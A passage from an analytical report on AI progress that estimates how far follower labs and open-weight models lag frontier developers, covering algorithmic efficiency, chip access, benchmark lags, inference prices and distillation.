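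Another assumption, that a new method helps equally at every scale, did not hold in experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute. They estimate that about a decade of better algorithms may have made training only 20 times as efficient for someone working with 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. At the compute levels of large models in 2023, they extrapolate a 3,360-fold gain from the same algorithms.

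In the lag formula, g should therefore be the gain at the follower's own scale. If new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of six a year for the leader but only four for a follower with a tenth of the compute, the lag is 20 months instead of 15. The correction is probably modest for a company one order of magnitude behind and large for a university group four or five orders behind.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. A follower with a fixed number of chips would stop improving, no matter how many papers the leader published. To the extent that real progress works this way, extra chips are worth more to a follower than the formula implies, because they also let it use methods it already knows about.

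### Diminishing returns and "meek" models

A lag of several years might not matter much if the leader's extra years of progress brought little improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this is where current methods lead. They compare a leader whose spending grows every year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training. Their measure is loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, which falls as a power of effective compute. The gap between the two is

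loss gap = A × [(g_a × g_h)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(g_a × g_h × g_i)^t × C₀]^(−α)

The first term is the meek developer's loss and the second is the leader's. Both terms leave out a floor of 1.7, which neither developer's loss can fall below. C₀ is the compute both developers start with, about 10²⁰ FLOP. Both benefit as algorithms improve by a factor g_a of 2.8 a year and hardware by a factor g_h of 1.4. Only the leader increases its spending, by a factor g_i of about 3.6 a year. A is 1,070 and α is 0.155, both from published scaling laws. These values give the following results.

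| Years after the start | Leader's spending relative to the meek developer's | Loss gap | Meek developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The loss gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, even though the leader's spending grows much faster than the meek developer's. The meek developer's lag in years keeps growing throughout, but each year of lag corresponds to a smaller difference in loss. The last row is only arithmetic, since it would have the leader spending about as much as the world economy produces in a year.

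The result is fairly robust to the spending assumption. When Gundlach and colleagues let the leader's spending stop growing after five years, the loss gap hardly changed, because extra spending was already improving the leader's model very little. The timing of the peak is less robust. An older scaling law with a flatter curve puts it at about ten years.

People who only want to run a model catch up sooner than people who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of the model a user can run on a fixed budget grows about ninefold a year. Such a user can eventually run the largest model available, which closes the gap. In data on commercial models, the gap on MMLU-Pro between the best model overall and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed. When they compared models by size instead, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the evidence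 was inconclusive, with hints that the gap was steady or growing.

Developers' behaviour gives some further support for diminishing returns. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that developers improve most in the capabilities where they lag. Weakness in a developer's own previous model explained this better than strength in its rivals' models. But some of the pattern could be noise, because an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one whatever the developer does.

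The bigger problem is that loss may not measure the right thing. Kaplan's figures for the three Sonnet models suggest that two developers could reach similar pretraining loss while their models still differ greatly in what they can do after reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their argument is less certain for models that learn from their own attempts or from synthetic data, and for contests in which a small advantage decides who wins.

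### Which gaps close and which stay open

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, extend the argument from loss to any measure of performance that improves smoothly with compute. Suppose the follower's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b. For a measure P, the gap closes in the long run if

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

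They call a measure "meek" if this holds for every such pair of growth rates, and "mighty" if it doesn't. They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, because the leader and the follower both rise towards the same limit, even though the leader gets close to it first.

For a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also assumes a technical condition that rules out erratic growth.) Taking one logarithm turns the two developers' compute into t log b + log C₀ and t log a + log C₀. These keep moving apart, but their ratio settles at log b ÷ log a. Taking a second logarithm turns a fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so the gap in a measure that grew like log log C would settle at a constant. A measure that grows faster also keeps a gap, which in most cases widens.

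Log log C grows so slowly that, with natural logarithms, it rises only from 3.8 to 4.5 as compute goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP. In practice, almost any useful measure without a ceiling will therefore favour the leader. The classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though gaps then take longer to close.

Scores on a fixed test converge because they cannot exceed 100 per cent, but scores on a scale built from many tests may not. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their common scale, which underlies the ECI, rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, which is much faster than log log C. A follower could therefore eventually match the leader on every test that exists today and still fall steadily further behind on the index as new, harder tests replaced the old ones.

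Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers using coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants its code to be correct as often as possible. No agent can do better than 100 per cent, so this engineer will see less and less difference between a cheap model and the most expensive one. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with an acceptable error rate. Task length has no obvious limit, so this engineer will keep finding the expensive model better.

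The two engineers may be looking at the same underlying improvement. If a task has n steps and the agent gets each one wrong with probability ε, it finishes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. An agent that errs on 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while one that errs on 0.1 per cent has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. The second agent can take on work ten times as long, although its accuracy per step is less than one percentage point higher. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the task fail, which is too pessimistic for agents that notice and correct their mistakes.

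Whether the leader's advantage in reliability lasts also depends on how reliability is measured. Engineers often count it in "nines", where 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. A company running a million tasks would have 10,000 failures at two nines and 1,000 at three, and it might pay a great deal for the difference. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. The number of nines therefore rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling, so the leader's advantage lasts on this measure.

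The right measure depends on what people need. A chess engine on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a stronger engine. Some dangerous capabilities may be similar, with most of the harm becoming possible once a model can guide a novice through a certain procedure. A follower will eventually cross such a threshold if its effective compute keeps growing. But where only the best model wins, as in a competition for a single contract, even a tiny advantage can decide the outcome.

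The theorems apply only to the long run. Even a gap that eventually closes normally widens first, and the theorems don't show how long that takes. They also require the follower's effective compute to keep growing. If leading companies kept all their advances secret and the follower couldn't get better chips, it might stop gaining altogether.

### Cheaper chips for everyone and more chips for followers

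Different kinds of wider access to chips affect the lag quite differently. Suppose a leader has 100,000 chips and a follower has 10,000, with g at 6 and everything else as in the lag formula. The table shows how three changes affect when the leader and the follower each reach a given capability.

| Change | Leader gets there | Follower gets there | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.4 months |
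| Prices halve and both double their chips | 4.6 months sooner | 4.6 months sooner | 15.4 months |
| The follower gets 20,000 new chips | No change | 7.4 months sooner | 8.1 months |
| 20,000 of the leader's chips go to the follower | 1.5 months later | 7.4 months sooner | 6.6 months |

Cheaper chips let both developers reach the capability sooner but don't change the interval between them. Epoch AI makes the same point about better methods, which leave a tenfold gap in compute at tenfold if both sides benefit equally. Giving new chips to the follower shortens the interval without affecting the leader. Moving existing chips from the leader to the follower shortens it a little more, but only because this slows the leader, and the follower gets the capability no earlier than it would with new chips.

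A one-time fall in prices leaves the lag unchanged. But if prices begin to fall at a permanently faster rate and both developers keep their spending constant, effective compute grows faster and the lag shortens, as in the lower rows of the earlier table. Followers then reproduce old capabilities sooner, although the leader still has ten times as much compute.

A price cut rarely helps leaders and followers equally, because they are short of chips for different reasons. A leader that has already bought every chip its suppliers can deliver gains little from a lower price, while a follower that was short of money gains a lot. If an export rule keeps the follower from buying chips, a price cut helps only the leader, and the gap widens. Leaders that design their own accelerators, as Google and Amazon do, can also get more computing per dollar in ways that followers don't share.

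## How long does a new capability take to spread?

Open-weight models usually match a leading closed model's scores two to ten months after the closed model's release. (Customers can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls.) The measured lag depends largely on which tests the researchers chose and what they counted as a match. An open-weight release is a good marker of spread because the developer can't take it back. Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so these lags overlap with the lag between American and Chinese models.

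### Reading a lag off a capability curve

The best score so far by a closed model, plotted against time, forms a staircase that rises whenever a developer releases a better closed model. An open model's lag is the horizontal distance from its score back to the step where a closed model first reached that level. The vertical distance from the open model up to the staircase is the gap in points.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind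 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

The lag grows by a day every day until the next open release, so it is shorter on release day than on average. If open developers released a model every four months, and each model was two months behind at release, the lag would climb from two months to six between releases and average four.

The measured lag also depends on the index. Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind on the ECI but only 95 days behind on Raschka's index, even though Raschka counted to a later date, when the weights became public. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* also found that the lag on the ECI changed differently over time from the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index.

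### Three months, four months or seven

In October 2025, Epoch AI published its first estimate of open models' average lag on the ECI. From January 2023 to October 2025, the lag averaged 3.5 months (90 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI rounded to "around 3 months", and the gap averaged 7 points (interval 0 to 14). In May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May of that year and got four months and 8 points (interval 7 to 11 points). This is only weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the procedure had changed slightly.

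Four months also seems too short for 8 points. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points should take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Most of the discrepancy comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, even if the closed model is probably better. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The gap in points does not allow for this uncertainty.

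The measured lag depends on which score differences count as a tie. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November, so by the strict rule the lag was about five months. If any difference under three points counts as a tie, Kimi K2.6 matches every leader before OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9 on 5 February, and the lag falls to two and a half months.

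The one-month difference between the six- and seven-month estimates is within the margin of error. The interval of 7 to 11 points converts to 6 to 9.4 months, and the frontier moves in jumps, so it won't match an average slope exactly. Six or seven months is the better estimate of how long ago the leading models were at the open models' level. The four-month estimate resolves uncertainty in the open models' favor.

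### Lags on particular skills

The lag varies widely between skills, which a single average doesn't show. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result on visual reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag on METR's time horizon. The table also includes a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks that separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't download.

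| Kind of test | Lag of open models | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | 2026 | 17-benchmark comparison |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 2026 | 17-benchmark comparison |
| Short cyber tasks | 4–5 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | Almost 7 months or more | July 2026 | AISI |
| Cyber index | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
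| Length of software task | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |

The 17-benchmark comparison measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model doing the same. Thresholds on each test were usually five percentage points apart. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The comparison used about 110 such intervals. It excluded thresholds that no open model had yet crossed, so the result describes gaps that have closed and can't be used to predict how long current gaps will last.

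AISI's short tasks test specific skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. On 70 of them, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a longer test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them.

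AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. But in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. Open models had not matched them when AISI published. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The longer lag that Barry found in October doesn't prove that the gap widened again, because the tests were different.

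A model half a year behind the leading models can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

Mozilla's estimate also shows why a lag in months can be misleading. Mozilla found that the time horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can therefore handle tasks

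2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

times as long as open models can. At METR's more recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long. When the frontier speeds up, a constant lag in months is a growing difference in what users can do.

Open models are strongest in some kinds of coding. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 led a ranking for building web pages and was within a point of the leading closed model on a test of work in a computer terminal. On professional knowledge work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means that Claude Fable 5 should win about 63 per cent of comparisons between the two. The difference is larger for finding several facts in a very long document, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, and most of the figures in its skill comparison come from companies testing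 their own products.

### Biases in both directions

Tuning models to public benchmarks probably makes the measured lags shorter than the real ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones because they want to be seen as close behind. Lambert still considers their models strong, and says users notice their weakness mainly as a lack of robustness, for example in long sessions.

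The difference between public and private benchmark results fits this suspicion but may exaggerate the problem. To keep their questions secret, private testers often have outside companies host Chinese models, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to some of the material in one private mathematics benchmark, which could have made the best closed models look more advanced than they were. The estimate of eight to ten months could therefore be too high, although four to six is probably too low.

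Unreleased models also complicate estimates of the lag, because leading developers may reach a score internally long before any customer can use the model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that Anthropic took about 114 days to go from a trained Mythos model to releasing Claude Fable 5. If an open developer released a matching model four months after the leader's release, with no delay of its own, a 114-day delay by the leader would make the real technical lag nearly eight months. Open developers also need time to prepare a release, so the lag should be adjusted only by the difference between the two delays. Release dates are still the right measure of when the public gets a capability, but a lag based on them can shrink because the leader has become more cautious about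 releasing models.

Measurement is also weakest in the fields that leading developers have entered most recently. Lambert estimates that the industry changes what it tests every 12 to 18 months, and that it gets better at measuring a type of work the longer it focuses on it. Closed developers are now moving into fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where there is little evidence on how open models compare. Lambert expects open models to struggle to keep up in these fields.

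### Does the gap open and close in cycles?

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think that a leading lab jumps ahead with an advance and then others work out how it was done and catch up, so a single trend line is the wrong way to describe the gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era.

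Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up has roughly halved with each era. In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 on a combined scale where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and open models didn't close that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The second era, of reasoning models, began with o1-preview, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up after 8.5 months. In the third era, of agents that carry out long tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

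The gap does seem to open and close in cycles. Epoch AI also found that it sometimes disappeared, as when Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. An average gap therefore depends on which part of a cycle it covers.

The halving is less convincing. It rests on three eras, which Cloutier and colleagues defined with hindsight, and going from 8.5 months to six is a drop of less than a third. Leaders were also releasing models more often, every 51 days in the third era compared with every 120 in the second. So although open models caught up in less time, their lag grew from about two of the leaders' release intervals to about three.

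Other evidence on the trend is contradictory. The 17-benchmark comparison found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, while AISI found the cyber gap narrowing. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a line through the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't trust the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index, where the best open model scored 337 and the best closed one scored 368.

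On balance, the lag shows no clear trend. The formula in the previous section predicts a steady lag when leaders and followers increase their compute at the same rate.

### From the data centre to a home computer

Many open-weight models are too big for anything but a server. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long it took for frontier performance to reach a single gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The limit is memory:

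memory needed = model weights + working memory for the text + software overhead

The RTX 5090 has 29.8 gibibytes of memory, of which Epoch AI set aside 6.6 for about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of text and 2 for overhead. The rest holds a model of roughly 40 billion parameters if the weights are compressed to about half a byte each. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 15 gibibytes of working memory, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. The lag is therefore probably longer for reasoning models.

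Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models under the size limit and another to the best models of any size, then measured the average lag between the two. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 6.3 on Artificial Analysis's index. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users compare two answers and vote for the better one. Small models may do relatively well on fixed tests because their developers tune them for those tests. If so, the LM Arena figure is closer to what users experience. But small models were gaining faster on LM Arena, by 125 Elo points a year compared with 80 at the frontier.

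More recent figures from Mozilla are in points instead of months. In September 2026, the best model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fitted on one GPU scored 23 points below.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Most people rent AI models instead of running them, so a capability also spreads when its price falls. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and calculated what it cost to run each model through a whole benchmark. This is better than comparing prices per token, because reasoning models use many more tokens to answer a question. They then fitted

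log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where the logit is a transformation suited to scores that can't exceed 100 per cent. β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware prices |
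|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7–32) | – | – |

The second column of figures covers only open-weight models and is meant to control for competition. Any company can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it, while the owner of a closed model can charge a large markup and cut it when rivals appear. The restriction makes little difference in science but reduces the yearly fall in price by more than half in mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues then divide by the improvement in hardware, which gives the same performance for 30 per cent less money each year. They attribute the remaining factor of about three to better algorithms.

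The intervals overlap so much that the size of the competition effect is very uncertain. Closed developers might also have private methods that cut their costs faster, which would produce the same pattern without any change in markups. The software result is also compatible with no fall in price.

Prices fell fastest for the most capable models, by a factor of 31 a year in the top band of science scores and 1.7 in the lowest. Mozilla's figure for GPT-4, an older level of performance, is between the two, with the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 falling by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or roughly three a year. Prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

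In AISI's cyber tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The gap between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12, was much smaller. Both comparisons are between an expensive closed model and a cheap open one, so the price gaps probably reflect a good deal of markup as well as technical progress.

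A yearly fall in price converts to a lag in the same way as a gain in training efficiency. If the price of a given score falls by a factor of 5.3 a year, someone with a tenth of the money needed today can afford it after ln 10 ÷ ln 5.3 = 1.4 years, or about 17 months. For mathematics scores, where the yearly factor is 11.7, the wait is 11 months. The newest capabilities stay expensive, however. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the benchmarks, unadjusted for score, had stayed level or risen because developers had used the savings to build larger models that reason for longer.

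## How much of the lag do chips explain?

A shortage of chips could explain the whole lag between leading AI developers and their followers, but it doesn't explain why the lag isn't longer. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 15 months behind if neither adds chips, or a little over eight months behind if both expand at the same rate, but the lag on broad measures of capability is usually four to seven months.

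Followers may be improving faster than those calculations assume. The 15-month figure relies on the finding by Ho and colleagues that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but their analysis excluded models distilled from stronger ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes such models. It finds that the least compute any model had needed to reach a given capability level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. At those rates, a tenfold gap in compute means a lag of only seven to ten months. The paper's overall best guess is a factor of 20 a year, but its 80 per cent range is wide, from 2 to 200. Some of the apparent gain may also come from developers tuning newer models to the tests.

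Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who also led the sixfold estimate, considers three ways a follower could make up for having fewer chips. It could invent better methods faster than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

### Inventing and copying

Followers probably don't invent faster than leaders, because leaders can run more experiments and pay more for the people who design them. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that the difference is about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living.

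Copying is more promising, because a follower can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to make other developers try it. In late 2020, DeepMind showed that its system AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes with great accuracy, but it didn't publish the details until July 2021. That same day, a small academic team published its own system, RoseTTAFold, built in under seven months. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture or training methods.

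RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, averaging 80.3 per cent against 90.2 on proteins from the competition that made AlphaFold 2 famous. The team trained RoseTTAFold on only 64 GPUs for four weeks, or about 43,000 chip-hours, while DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on newer chips. Academics could copy AlphaFold 2 because they could afford to train a similar model, but they can't afford to train a frontier language model.

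Reasoning models spread quickly too. Several labs released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, some using much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as much. Ho also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had probably finished o1 before the announcement, so the real lags were probably longer than the release dates suggest.

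A follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the leaders would gain another 3.5 points in that time. In practice, followers also have to run experiments to find out what works.

In one economic estimate that Ho cites, a 10 per cent rise in research spending by other firms in the same field raises a company's market value by 2 to 3 per cent. Market value is a poor stand-in for AI capability, but this benefit from others' research looks too small to offset a tenfold gap in compute.

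Leaders can copy too. They read published research, hire from smaller labs and can study any open-weight model. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. Leaders also try to keep their own knowledge from reaching competitors. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment of its research, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

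### Distillation

Distillation favours followers more clearly than copying does, because a leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. In strict distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the text the teacher produces, but training on that text can still transfer a good deal of the teacher's ability.

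DeepSeek showed how much by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. The table gives the results on AIME, a mathematics competition; MATH, a set of somewhat easier problems; and GPQA Diamond. Model sizes count only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
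| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but lost nearly two-thirds of it on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, it scored little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. Distillation therefore looks much more powerful when tested only on MATH. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only by several times on GPQA Diamond.

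The distillation itself takes very little compute. The examples came to about 4 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a five-thousandth of the compute that went into R1. But Alibaba had already pretrained the students, and without that pretraining they could not have learned much from R1's examples.

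The evidence on broader capability is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation contributed at most a factor of six. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is plausibly several times smaller than GPT-5, yet users preferred GPT-5 in only about 56 per cent of comparisons. GPT-5-mini does noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. These examples measure savings in data and model size, neither of which translates directly into training compute.

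How much followers distil is also uncertain. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a similar allegation by OpenAI against Moonshot. Both accusers compete with the labs they accuse. According to Anthropic, MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Some researchers look for distillation by comparing the words that different models overuse. One comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but Ho isn't sure how much weight it deserves.

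Distillation also has limits. Leading developers can keep their best models private or restrict who may use them. A model distilled from a reasoning model usually still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires chips and training environments. Ho would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original kept the same broad range of skills.

Epoch AI's "weak guess" is that distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. If distillation made followers three times as efficient, the 15-month lag would fall to about eight months. The eight-month lag, which applies when both sides keep adding chips, would fall to about four and a half. The observed lag is therefore consistent with a large contribution from distillation, or with almost none if followers' compute has kept pace with leaders'.

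### Compute at the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues offer a more direct way to separate chips from methods. Their regression, on the 809 models described earlier, is

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + company + model

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of questions a model gets right to questions it gets wrong, adjusted for guessing. "Period" covers methods that the whole field shares, "company" covers a developer's own methods, and "model" covers whatever remains. If a leader's model scores 80 per cent, a model with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would score about 65 per cent.

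Dividing any of the other terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the power of the result converts the term into a compute saving. The period effect for the newest models is 0.69, which gives 10^0.88, the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods.

The next table applies the regression to two pairs of models. The first pair is the best model in the earliest period, Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5. The second is Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B, which each needed unusually little compute to pass 15 per cent. Entries are changes in log-odds, and the first total is slightly off because of rounding.

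| Source of the change | Best model (score rises from 30% to 85%) | Cheapest model above 15% (score rises from 17% to 18%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement at the frontier, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size. Better methods made up for the fiftyfold cut in compute below the frontier.

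The frontier result depends heavily on a rough outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, because OpenAI hasn't published the figure. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model, and compute still contributed the most, at 1.5, compared with 0.7 for shared methods.

That check has a problem too, because Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. Counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters, instead of the 37 billion it activates for each token, gives roughly the higher figure. With Epoch AI's figure and the same regression coefficients, compute's contribution drops from 1.5 to about 0.55, slightly less than that of shared methods. The same correction would raise DeepSeek's estimated efficiency advantage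 over small developers far above the regression's 2.3-fold figure.

The company effects are also imprecise. For OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the standard errors are almost as large as the effects themselves, so the regression doesn't show whether these companies have better private methods than small developers.

The sample also ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4.5, which also suggests that progress depends less on scale. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of the disclosure, the poster notes Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and a commenter replies that the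 largest Claude models may still have used more than that. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data.

*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress, almost the reverse of the result from Mertens and colleagues. They disagree partly because the regression counts a new method as algorithmic progress even if finding it took many chips. The leaders' tenfold advantage is in total compute spending, so it can matter a great deal even if their final training runs are small.

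### Reproducing GPT-3

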